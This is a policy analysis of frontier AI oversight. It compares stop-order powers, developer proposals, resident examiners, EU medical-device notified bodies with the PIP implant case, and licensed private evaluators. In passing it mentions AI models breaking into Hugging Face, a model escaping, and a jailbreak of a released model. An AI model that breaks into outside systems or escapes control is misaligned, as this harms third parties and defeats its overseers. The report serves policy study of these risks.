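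*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a broader power to block the release of certain models judged unsafe. Companies could challenge these decisions in federal court. Developers would also have a legal duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the tests.

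A few days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that favours stronger AI rules, joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations in a letter to Senate leaders. They asked that government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards. Such standards would make corrective orders easier to defend, because an official could point to the requirement a developer had failed to meet.

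### What Anthropic has proposed

Anthropic published its framework on 10 June, two days before the Fable 5 order. The company thought there should ultimately be a way to block or deter the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, and it offered legislators several options for doing this.

In one design, an agency reviews the developer's published reports and looks for any of four violations:

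- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or independent evaluation.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently qualified or disinterested.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards.

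For a violation, the agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use.

Anthropic then lists optional safeguards against overreach. The most restrictive, which it calls "cabined discretion", would let the agency act only on those four violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. Suppose government scientists test Model A and get the 80 per cent result, but the independent evaluator has reported that the risk is low. The agency could not block the model because of that result. It would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, was rushed or was denied access, or convince the evaluator to change its mind.

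There are good reasons for such a limit. Anthropic wants to avoid "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power", and an official who may act on a personal view of the risk can use that power to punish one company or help another. Developers could check for the four violations in advance, but they can't easily predict how a new political appointee will judge a model. The limit also separates those who judge the science from those who impose the penalty. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the limit, since it is one of the few companies the agency would regulate.

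The objection is that the evaluators would really be making the decision. Under Anthropic's proposal, the developer hires the evaluator, although Anthropic suggests pooled funding, public ratings and random assignment to stop developers from picking a lenient one. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Haykel and Kimball set out minimum conditions for any federal law, and those conditions would exclude this option. They want government always to keep the authority to act when private reviewers fail, and write that "no arrangement of private assurers can ever substitute for that authority". They also point out that an independent market for this work doesn't exist yet.

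A further problem is that the fourth violation lets the agency act against a developer that honestly reports a significant risk, but not against one that writes a milder report if its evaluator agrees. The limit would matter less if government scientists did the independent evaluation, because the agency could then act on their findings. Anthropic would like to see this eventually.

The critics have the better argument. Anthropic's other safeguards already deal with most of the danger of arbitrary power. The agency would have to treat equally capable models alike, developers could get a fast court review, and legislators could require the agency to go to court before imposing any remedy, so an agency that acted on its own tests would still have to convince a judge. Forbidding the agency to use its tests at all would help protect developers from an agency with bad motives, but it would also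 prevent the agency from acting on good evidence.

In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been offering to legislators. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block only models that might cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would have to take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington. No other part of government could suspend a model. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represents the proposals in the June framework.

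Anthropic's draft sets harm thresholds close to those in the FRONTIER Act, but the order of events differs. Under section 8 the model stops first and a judge may review the decision weeks later, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model stays available until a judge agrees to stop it. A judge can act quickly when the evidence is clear, but if it is as disputed as it was in the Fable 5 jailbreak, the delay could be long and the public would bear the risk in the meantime.

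OpenAI's blueprint, published the same month as Anthropic's framework, is weaker on this point. Khan (2026) explains in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the blueprint would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluators could not block the model. If they missed their deadline, the developer could release it anyway.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what ground |
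|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Commerce secretary, with court review of final orders | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Lieu and Moran's bill | Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies, including loss of control |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Government, subject to challenge in court | Certain models judged unsafe, details unsettled |
| Anthropic's framework, most restrictive option | An agency, possibly only through a court | Four listed violations |
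| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Risk above the harm thresholds |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Evaluators have no power to block | None |

### Examiners who stay inside the company

All these powers depend on officials finding out about a problem in time. Americans for Responsible Innovation would therefore put federal examiners inside each frontier developer, as the Federal Reserve does at the largest American banks. The group's *The Frontier Scenario*, by Morgan Plummer, describes how this might work at a fictional company called Unicorn AI.

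A team of 10 to 12 examiners works permanently at Unicorn. They can read its internal test results, reports from staff who test its safeguards by attacking them, and records of who raised concerns with whom. They don't approve research or take part in product decisions. Because they are there every day, they notice when an evaluation that used to take six weeks takes two, and they can ask why.

Unicorn must notify the government 45 days before it starts using a new model internally. Specialists from a national laboratory then have 30 days to test a version of it without its usual safeguards, using tools that Unicorn has never seen. If they find nothing, Unicorn can go ahead. The specialists must give a written reason to get more time. The model goes through another evaluation before public release, but training needs no permission.

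In the story, the specialists get further than Unicorn's own testers on hacking tasks and conclude that the model has crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. The chief examiner sends a findings letter, and Unicorn has seven days to respond with a plan. Unicorn pauses internal use while it repeats its tests and adds safeguards, as its own safety framework requires. The case does not require an emergency order, which Plummer reserves for imminent and severe dangers that existing standards did not anticipate and for rare cases such as flagrant disregard of the rules.

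This arrangement is promising because it catches the bad safety case before the model is in use and allows a response milder than a shutdown. It would also have given officials a chance to hear about the OpenAI break-in from someone other than OpenAI. In the story, Unicorn is the twelfth company covered, so the arrangement would take roughly 120 to 144 resident examiners, plus the specialists.

But Unicorn cooperates at every stage, and a real company might dispute the result and ask for proof. In banking, the Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's March 2023 collapse concluded that Fed supervisors had found serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. The bank still had 31 unresolved findings when it failed. The comparison is imperfect because the bank was not among the giant banks whose supervision Plummer takes as a model. Even so, examiners who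 can see a problem also need the power to order a fix and the willingness to use it.

### When an order comes too late

A stop-order system tends to leave dangerous models on sale because nobody has noticed the danger or can prove it yet. Officials can also make the opposite mistake and hastily shut down a harmless model. Section 8 limits the harm from that error by making every order expire, but no deadline forces the secretary to answer an evaluator's referral, so the secretary can ignore a warning.

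Relying on stop orders is reasonable when the developer runs the model on its own servers and the danger becomes visible before much harm is done. If someone publishes a way around the model's filters, the developer can switch the model off the next day. Anyone who has already obtained instructions for making a pathogen will keep them, but no one else will be able to get them from the model.

The power to stop a model works badly for accidents inside the company. OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face by the time any official could have ordered a halt. Anthropic's framework would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, so an agency might learn of a model's escape two weeks after the developer did.

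The case for making a developer wait is clearest when it plans to publish a model's weights. Section 8 would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It could stop the developer from hosting the model or distributing more copies, but a stranger running a downloaded copy on a private computer might not be covered and would be very hard to find. The bill treats releasing weights as a change that can require a new risk assessment, but it lets the developer publish its safety report at the moment of release, so the secretary could first learn of the plan when thousands of people already had the model. The developer should therefore have to give notice and wait for a decision before publishing weights, even if it could sell the same model as a hosted service without permission.

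## How do notified bodies decide on medical devices, and how well has it worked?

In the European Union, a private organisation usually decides whether a new pacemaker or hip implant may go on sale. EU law calls these organisations notified bodies because a member state designates them and then notifies the European Commission. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body.

The system has certified thousands of devices without a large public agency. It also missed a fraud that lasted for years and affected women around the world, and the stricter rules that followed led to long delays. Some of its rules for supervising private reviewers would suit frontier AI, but there are too few frontier developers to support a similar market for reviewers.

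### How a private firm gets the power to refuse

The current rules, set out in the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, have applied since May 2021. A firm that wants to become a notified body applies to the authority in its own country. Normally, three outside experts (one from the Commission and two from other member states) review the application and help the authority inspect the firm. A group of national regulators then makes a recommendation. The country can depart from the recommendation if it gives reasons, and can go ahead with the appointment even if the Commission objects. The fixed deadlines add up to about eight months, not counting the inspection or the time the firm needs to correct its faults.

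A designation covers only the types of device that the notified body is competent to assess. Every year the national authority must audit the body on site. It must also watch the body's auditors at work in a factory and recheck a sample of their assessments. The authority and outside experts fully reassess the body after three years and every four years after that. If a body no longer meets the requirements and its government does nothing, the Commission can withdraw the designation itself.

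A notified body cannot advise manufacturers on designing or marketing their devices, and its assessors' pay must not depend on their findings. Someone who used to work for a manufacturer cannot assess its devices for three years after leaving. But the manufacturer still pays the notified body, and in other industries that arrangement has made auditors more lenient.

The Regulation also has rules to stop manufacturers from shopping around for a lenient reviewer. A manufacturer cannot apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment. Its application must disclose any earlier refusal and any application it withdrew before another body had decided. Notified bodies must tell each other about such withdrawals and record refused certificates in a public database. A manufacturer can still apply to a second body after a refusal, but that body will know about the refusal.

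### How a heart valve gets its certificate

Most manufacturers of low-risk devices, such as ordinary wheelchairs, declare for themselves that their products meet the rules. A company that has developed a new artificial heart valve needs a notified body to certify it, because heart valves belong to class III, the highest-risk class. The company normally has to run a clinical trial first.

The body first reviews the company's quality management system, the procedures the company uses to design, make and monitor its products. Auditors visit the factory, and staff who know the technology then examine the technical file, which contains the design, test results, risk analysis and clinical data. They can demand more tests or run their own. They also write an assessment of the clinical evidence, including whether the valve's benefits outweigh its risks.

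Because the valve is a class III implant, the body must usually send this assessment to the Commission, which passes it to a panel of independent experts. The panel has 21 days to decide whether to give an opinion, based mainly on whether the device is novel or similar devices have caused new safety concerns. It has 60 days in total to deliver the opinion. If the panel finds the evidence too weak, the body may have to advise restricting the valve to certain patients or carrying out further studies. The body can disregard the panel's opinion, but it must justify this in writing, and the Commission publishes both the opinion and the justification. If the panel misses its deadline, the body can continue without it.

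The rule is stricter if the valve also contains a medicine, for example in a coating. The notified body must then consult a medicines regulator about the substance. Unlike the expert panel, which only advises, the regulator can block the certificate by giving an unfavourable opinion.

The notified body's own employees must make the final decision, and the body cannot subcontract it. The body can refuse the certificate or limit the valve's use to particular groups of patients. The company has to wait for the decision before selling the valve, although a national authority can make an exception in the interest of public health.

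A certificate lasts for up to five years. During that time the body audits the company at least once a year and must approve any change that could affect the valve's safety. If the company stops meeting the requirements and doesn't correct the problem by a deadline, the body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate. National regulators can also act against a dangerous device even if its certificate is valid.

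### The PIP breast implants

Several hundred thousand women worldwide received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. PIP had a certificate for implants made with medical-grade silicone, but it filled most of them with a cheaper industrial silicone. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and PIP collapsed. A French court later sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

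TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined. PIP's employees hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. TÜV argued that PIP had deceived it too, and that its job was to check the production process rather than the contents of the implants.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German courts asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, what the law had required of TÜV. It ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, but that a body with evidence that a device might break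 the rules had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations, according to the court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017).

The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients. It left it to national law to decide when a patient can sue one, and the results have varied. Schmitt lost in Germany in June 2017 because the courts had found no warning signs that should have made TÜV look further. In a separate PIP case in 2020, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that patients could in principle claim damages from a notified body.

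French courts twice overturned rulings on whether TÜV was liable to PIP's victims. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An appeal court reversed that ruling in 2015, and women who had received interim compensation had to return it. France's highest civil court overturned the appeal ruling in 2018, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent.

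TÜV's defence is partly convincing, since a determined fraudster can fool an honest auditor and the law at the time did not clearly require more. But checking invoices against finished products is an easy and obvious precaution, and the threat of lawsuits did not make TÜV take it. The women who sued waited years to learn whether TÜV owed them compensation.

### The rules after PIP

In 2013 the Commission required outside experts to take part in designating notified bodies and recommended that the bodies make unannounced visits to manufacturers. The 2017 Regulation now requires a notified body to visit each manufacturer without warning at least once every five years and to test samples from the factory, the market or both.

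For class III devices, which include breast implants, the notified body must also test essential parts or materials. Where appropriate, it must check that the quantities of these that the manufacturer made or bought match the number of finished devices. This resembles the check Schmitt thought would have exposed PIP. A surprise visit every five years is a modest deterrent on its own, but a manufacturer cannot easily tamper with a device that the notified body obtains on the open market.

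The Regulation also requires lead auditors to stop auditing a manufacturer, generally after three years, so that they don't become too comfortable with it.

### Refusals and waiting times

The latest figures come from the *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), a survey that the Austrian National Public Health Institute conducted for the Commission. It covers the period up to 28 February 2026 and includes all 53 notified bodies for medical devices and diagnostic tests, 52 of which handle devices under the Medical Device Regulation.

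| Measure under the Medical Device Regulation | Total to February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Applications | 31,902 |
| Applications refused | 989 |
| Certificates issued | 18,010 |
| Usual time to certify a quality system | 13–18 months at 62% of bodies |
| Usual time to certify a quality system and a product | 13–18 months at 51% of bodies, longer at 41% |

Notified bodies have refused about 3 per cent of applications. Most of the reasons they gave had little to do with safety. In 30 per cent of cases the device was outside the body's designation, and in 25 per cent the application was incomplete. Some bodies mentioned unmet requirements or unresolved faults, but the survey counts these under "other", which makes up about a fifth of the reasons.

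The European refusal rate of 3 per cent is lower than that of Australia's offshore regulator, which refused about one safety case in six in 2025, but the two figures measure different things. The European rate is a share of all applications, including those still pending and thousands of requests to change existing certificates. Its count of refusals leaves out manufacturers that withdrew when they realised they would fail and those that fixed a fault after the notified body complained. Some bodies have also changed how they count refusals, which cut the running total from 1,157 to 918 in two months of 2025. The rate therefore doesn't measure how often a notified body stops a dangerous device.

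The figures are better evidence of delay. Waiting times are measured from when the manufacturer and the notified body sign a contract, and about 1,300 applications took more than six months to reach that point. Manufacturers cause much of the delay. Only 14 of the 52 bodies reported that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. An earlier Commission survey attributed 58 per cent of the process time to manufacturers and 42 per cent to notified bodies, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*.

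The EU also introduced the stricter rules before it had enough notified bodies to apply them. In March 2023, nearly two years after the Regulation took effect, it had only 39. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* reports that the EU extended the transition several times because notified bodies could not keep up. New devices have had to wait for the stricter review, but many devices with certificates under the old rules can stay on sale without passing it until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk.

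The shortage may be easing. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* that the number of certificates grew by 45 per cent in 2025 after roughly doubling the year before. The notified bodies' staff shrank for the first time in over a decade as their workload fell. This is only partly good news, because RAPS also cites a study by the consultancy EY that found more than half of the EU's device companies had cut their product ranges to cope with the rules. Some of the discontinued products may have been unsafe, but others may not have earned enough to pay for a new certificate.

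### The proposal to revise the Regulation

In December 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the five-year expiry of certificates with periodic, risk-based reviews by notified bodies, to make the system lighter (Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025)). Some devices, including some software, would move to lower risk classes and might no longer need a notified body (Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025)). A summary from the European Parliament also mentions money for stronger oversight of the bodies and for support from the European Medicines Agency.

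The Parliament's health committee had adopted its position by 3 December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The committee largely kept the Commission's text (RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final version.

Replacing a fixed expiry date with risk-based reviews is sensible if notified bodies use the time they save on the most dangerous devices. But an expiring certificate forces the manufacturer to justify its device again, whereas one without an end date stays valid until somebody finds a reason to act.

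### What happens when a public agency decides

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually makes these decisions itself. The maker of a new heart valve must give the FDA reasonable assurance that the valve is safe and effective. Most medium-risk devices go through an easier process, in which the company argues that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Companies also pay the FDA fees, but they cannot take their application to a competing agency.

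The FDA noticed problems at PIP long before the French inspectors did. It inspected the factory in 2000, when PIP was selling saline implants in the United States, and sent the company a warning letter about its manufacturing, but PIP kept its European certificate for another decade.

Thomas Hwang and colleagues gathered more systematic evidence in a 2016 *BMJ* study of 309 heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that reached the European market between 2005 and 2010. Of those approved first in Europe, 27 per cent later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14 per cent of those approved first in the United States.

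This result favours the American system, but it doesn't show that public reviewers are better than private ones. The United States also demanded more evidence that high-risk devices worked, and that higher standard may explain the difference. The data also predate the EU's 2017 reforms. The FDA makes mistakes too. It cleared a metal hip implant made by DePuy through its easier route, and the company recalled the implant worldwide in 2010 because too many patients needed further surgery.

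### Where the EU AI Act uses notified bodies

The AI Act relies on notified bodies to assess some AI systems it classes as high-risk, but not frontier models. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the high-risk rules by more than a year for most listed uses and by a year for AI in regulated products.

| Type of AI | Who checks it before sale | Agreed start date |
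|---|---|---|
| AI in a product that already needs outside assessment, such as many medical devices | The notified body for that product | 2 August 2028 |
| Biometric systems, such as facial recognition | A notified body, or the provider itself if it has followed official standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |
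| General-purpose models, including frontier models | The developer itself | In force since August 2025 |

For biometric systems that police or immigration authorities will use, a public authority takes the place of the notified body.

The developer of Model A could therefore sell access to it in Europe without a certificate, although the Commission could still withdraw the model later. If another company built Model A into software for diagnosing cancer, a notified body might have to assess that software. It would check whether the software worked safely for patients, but would have no reason to test whether Model A could help an amateur make a pathogen.

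Revising the device rules could reduce even this role. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro* (2025) would also change the AI Act's list of product laws so that the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to medical devices. Software that moved to the lowest risk class would lose its outside medical review as well.

### What would carry over to frontier AI

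The best argument for notified bodies is that there are tens of thousands of applications to assess. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so a regulator has less reason to delegate the decision and could review their models itself if it could hire enough experts. If it relies on private evaluators for that expertise, it should not let developers choose among them. An AI evaluator with three clients might lose a third of its income by rejecting a model, whereas a notified body with hundreds of clients can more easily risk losing one.

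The procedural rules would transfer more easily. An AI regulator could bar developers from applying to several reviewers at once, publish refusals and require developers to disclose past refusals. It could also copy the annual inspections of reviewers and recheck a sample of their work. Americans are already debating private evaluators for AI, and these rules would improve any such system.

PIP's customers received a different product from the one TÜV had certified, and the same could happen with AI. An evaluator might approve a model with strong filters, and the developer might later weaken them because customers complained. The evaluator should therefore repeat its tests through ordinary customer accounts without telling the developer. It could also compare the developer's computing bills and declared training runs, much as a device auditor compares silicone purchases with finished implants.

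The European system would be too slow for frontier AI, because a model that waited 13 to 18 months for a certificate would be out of date. The wait might be much shorter with so few developers applying, but reviewers would have nothing as reliable as the established standards and clinical trials that device assessors can use.

A regulator would save time by certifying a developer's internal procedures and then requiring approval only for changes that could affect safety. This works for heart valves because engineers usually know which changes matter. It would be riskier for AI models because a small amount of extra training can remove safeguards or reveal abilities that earlier tests missed.

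The EU's repeated extensions also show the risk of setting a start date and hoping that enough reviewers will appear. A legislature that wants outside certification of AI should first make sure that a public body can do the work if private evaluators aren't ready. Otherwise it will have to choose between blocking new models and letting them through unchecked.

The rule for devices that contain medicines may be the most useful part of the system to copy. Under a similar rule for AI, a private evaluator could assess most of a safety case but could not certify a model if government scientists found its biological or cyber risks unacceptable. This would avoid the main flaw in the most restrictive option in Anthropic's framework, which is that an agency could not block Model A based on the agency's own tests.

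## Could licensed private evaluators decide for frontier AI?

Several American bills would have government license private organisations to judge whether frontier developers control their risks well enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, the most detailed of them, these evaluators would have less power than Europe's notified bodies. An evaluator that found a developer's safeguards inadequate would tell the developer and the Commerce Department, but the model would stay on sale.

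Licensed evaluators could be valuable reviewers because they would see inside companies that officials know little about. But they should not make the final decision, mainly because under the bill they would weigh a model's benefits against the risk of a catastrophe, which is a political judgement.

### Regulatory markets

The idea comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist. In 2019 she and Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, applied it to AI in the paper *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. Under their proposal, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars, and licenses private regulators, which compete to find good ways of achieving it. Each company must hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. Officials supervise the regulators and can withdraw a regulator's licence if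 its clients miss the target.

A private regulator of this kind would have more freedom than a notified body, which checks products such as heart valves against requirements the EU wrote. Nobody yet knows which detailed rules to write for frontier AI, which makes both this freedom and safety cases attractive.

Licensing private evaluators works best when the government can measure the outcome. For vehicles, officials can count crashes per million miles and see which evaluator's clients have the fewest. They can't do this for AI catastrophes, which are too rare to show whether one evaluator is better than another. Officials would have to judge evaluators by their methods, which would require much of the expertise they had hoped to get from the market.

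### How the idea reached the states and Congress

Fathom, an advocacy group, promotes a version of this scheme and calls the private bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by a Fathom staff member, describes bills, studies and pilots "from California to Connecticut".

Virginia has only told officials to study whether an IVO system would work, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Illinois has gone further with its yearly compliance audit. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that in September California created a framework for IVOs and a state register of AI auditors.

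Massachusetts may go further. Its Senate voted in July to require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. Mendelsohn (2026) explains in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the provision is part of an economic development bill, and that the House version doesn't include it. The two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree.

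Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in early June 2026. Seven weeks later they introduced a heavily revised version of its frontier AI provisions as the FRONTIER Act. The table compares the bill with the draft, as described in the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office.

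| | Draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire a licensed evaluator | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years |
| Who licenses evaluators | CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| Money for the licensing body | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees | None specified for licensing |
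| Authority to pay experts above normal federal rates | Yes | No |

The higher thresholds would probably cover about five companies. Smaller developers above a lower threshold would still need a yearly compliance audit, but the auditor would not need a licence.

### What a licensed evaluator would do

Under section 3 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill, an applicant for a license would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, how it would check that developers fix problems, and how it would keep up with the technology. The under secretary could license the applicant only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks would advise on these decisions.

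Under section 5, each of the largest developers hires a licensed evaluator and must give it timely access to the unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The developer can impose only narrow security rules, for example to protect trade secrets. If the developer materially restricts the evaluator's access, the evaluator must say so in its report. The evaluator also examines internal use, so it could look at a model before any customer had it.

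The evaluator reports at least every six months and sends each report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer can't soften it first. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the evaluator must report this within seven days. Only an imminent catastrophic risk triggers the 72-hour referral to the commerce secretary. The under secretary can also demand an extra assessment at any time, including to check earlier findings.

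An evaluator loses its licence if its plan was misleading, its methods become obsolete, it stops being independent or it fails in its duties. It also loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk, unless it can show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer was at fault for not making it.

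This gives evaluators a strong reason to put their doubts in writing. To protect themselves, they might also recommend every conceivable precaution, which would make it harder for officials to tell which warnings were serious. And if there were only two or three evaluators, the under secretary might hesitate to close one.

Losing the licence is the main penalty, because the bill sets no fines for evaluators and gives them broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms could afford to assess a model that might cause billions in damage. But the bill would rule out negligence claims like those that women with PIP breast implants brought against TÜV Rheinland.

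### What happens after an adverse opinion

Suppose an evaluator reads the records for Model A and finds that the testers ran it without web search. It repeats the test with web search on, and the model solves 55 per cent of the problems, above the developer's limit of 50 per cent. The evaluator doesn't think a catastrophe is imminent, but it recommends restricting the model to vetted laboratories.

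The developer replies that it will consider restrictions next quarter, and the evaluator responds that this is inadequate. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer must send the under secretary a summary of the findings that includes the evaluator's opinion. It must also publish a redacted copy of the report. During this process, anyone with an account can still use Model A.

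The bill sets no penalty for rejecting the evaluator's advice. It requires the under secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might lead to stronger enforcement, but it's unclear whether those rules would bind developers or only evaluators. The corrective orders in Trahan's November revision would address the problem more directly.

Publication would still put some pressure on the developer, because customers and investors could read that an expert with access to the company's records thought its safeguards were too weak. But with the six-monthly schedule, they might not read this until long after a model's release, since the bill does not require an assessment of each new model before it goes on sale.

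If an adverse opinion automatically blocked a model's release, the evaluator would become the decision-maker, and Congress would have to change much of the scheme. Evaluators would need to examine each model before release and meet a deadline, and Congress would have to decide whether a model could go on sale if they missed it. Developers would need a way to appeal. The evaluators' immunity would be harder to justify, and the developer's freedom to choose its evaluator would matter more. Evaluators might also become more reluctant to criticise a client if each serious criticism could cost the client hundreds of millions of dollars.

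It would be better for an evaluator's adverse opinion to pause the release for a short, fixed period while a public official decided. The warning would take effect immediately, but someone answerable to the public would make the final decision.

### Weighing benefits against a catastrophe

The evaluator has to decide whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is.

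If Model A had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, it would cause an average of 10 deaths a year. It could still pass if the evaluator expected its contribution to medical research to save 50 lives a year. Yet that chance is a thousand times the limit in the safety case described at the start, which allowed a 1 in 10 million chance each year of an event killing 1,000 people or more.

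The test also becomes easier to pass as models become more useful. A developer that expects its next model to cure several diseases could use the same argument to justify a much larger risk. Once the benefits outweigh the risk, the definition requires no further protection, even if a cheap filter would halve the danger. Australia's offshore rules would normally require a platform operator to add a protection like that.

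Medical regulators also weigh benefits against risks, and notified bodies do so for heart valves. But a heart valve's potential risks and benefits fall on the same patient, who can refuse it. Most of the people killed in an epidemic would never have used Model A or agreed to the risk. Biologists can help estimate how likely the epidemic is, but they aren't trained to judge how many lives saved by new drugs would justify the risk.

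Defenders of the bill could reply that every safety standard involves such a trade-off, and that the bill at least makes it explicit. After public consultation, the under secretary must also set minimum requirements for assessments, which could make the test more precise. This is a good answer if those requirements include a limit on risk. Otherwise each evaluator will set its own limit, whereas in a regulatory market the government is supposed to set the outcome and private experts judge whether a company has achieved it.

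### How much an auditor can conclude

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a more modest role for private reviewers. Auditors would use confidential information to check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and compare its practices with relevant standards. They would report their findings and how confident readers should be in them. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Fathom, that could gain from such a system.

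The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. At higher levels the auditor takes less on trust and can draw broader conclusions.

| Level | What the auditor works from | What the auditor can conclude | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information the company provides | Mainly whether a particular system has certain properties | Yes, this is the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, with less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company as a whole handles its risks | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
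| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across all relevant systems and processes | The same with more confidence, though some deception remains possible | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough independent evidence to check for deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | No |

An auditor at the lowest level could confirm that the version of Model A it received solves 31 per cent of the problems. An AAL-2 auditor could interview the testers and discover that they had left out web search. An auditor would have to reach AAL-4 to be sure the company hadn't hidden a more capable version.

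The FRONTIER Act doesn't specify a level, but its access rules look most like AAL-2. At that level, the evaluator can't rule out that the developer has misled it, yet it must judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It must also certify that its report is accurate and leaves out nothing important. It could honestly certify this only by stating what it had taken on trust, and officials should read a favourable report with those assumptions in mind.

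Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. If Model A's developer weakened a filter that the auditor had relied on, customers could no longer cite the old audit. Automated monitoring would check for such changes between full reviews. They recommend that a non-profit supervise the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American companies' accounts. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and government would approve its standards.

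### The case for private evaluators

Private firms can offer higher salaries than a government department, which matters when frontier developers are hiring the same people. CAISI's budget is only $15 million a year, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act (discussion draft)*. The office also calls private evaluators "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and expects them to use the kind of technology that developers use.

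The argument that private evaluators can pay more is stronger than the argument that they work faster. Congress could let an agency pay more, as the June draft proposed, but the agency would still struggle to match what AI companies offer. Being private doesn't make a reviewer fast. Notified bodies are mostly private and often take more than a year to finish a review, while Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, helped test Fable 5 before its release.

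Competition might also produce better methods. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the bill because it licenses evaluators instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom chief executive Andrew Freedman argues in *What They're Saying*, published by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, that a market of evaluators "accountable for real-world outcomes" can adapt better than fixed rules.

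The market would be small, with about five customers. Each developer would need only one evaluator, so competition would not normally produce a second opinion on the same model. The under secretary could order extra assessments to get one, and should do so regularly. If two evaluators with different methods disagreed about Model A, officials would learn something about both the model and the evaluators.

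### A market and an office that don't exist yet

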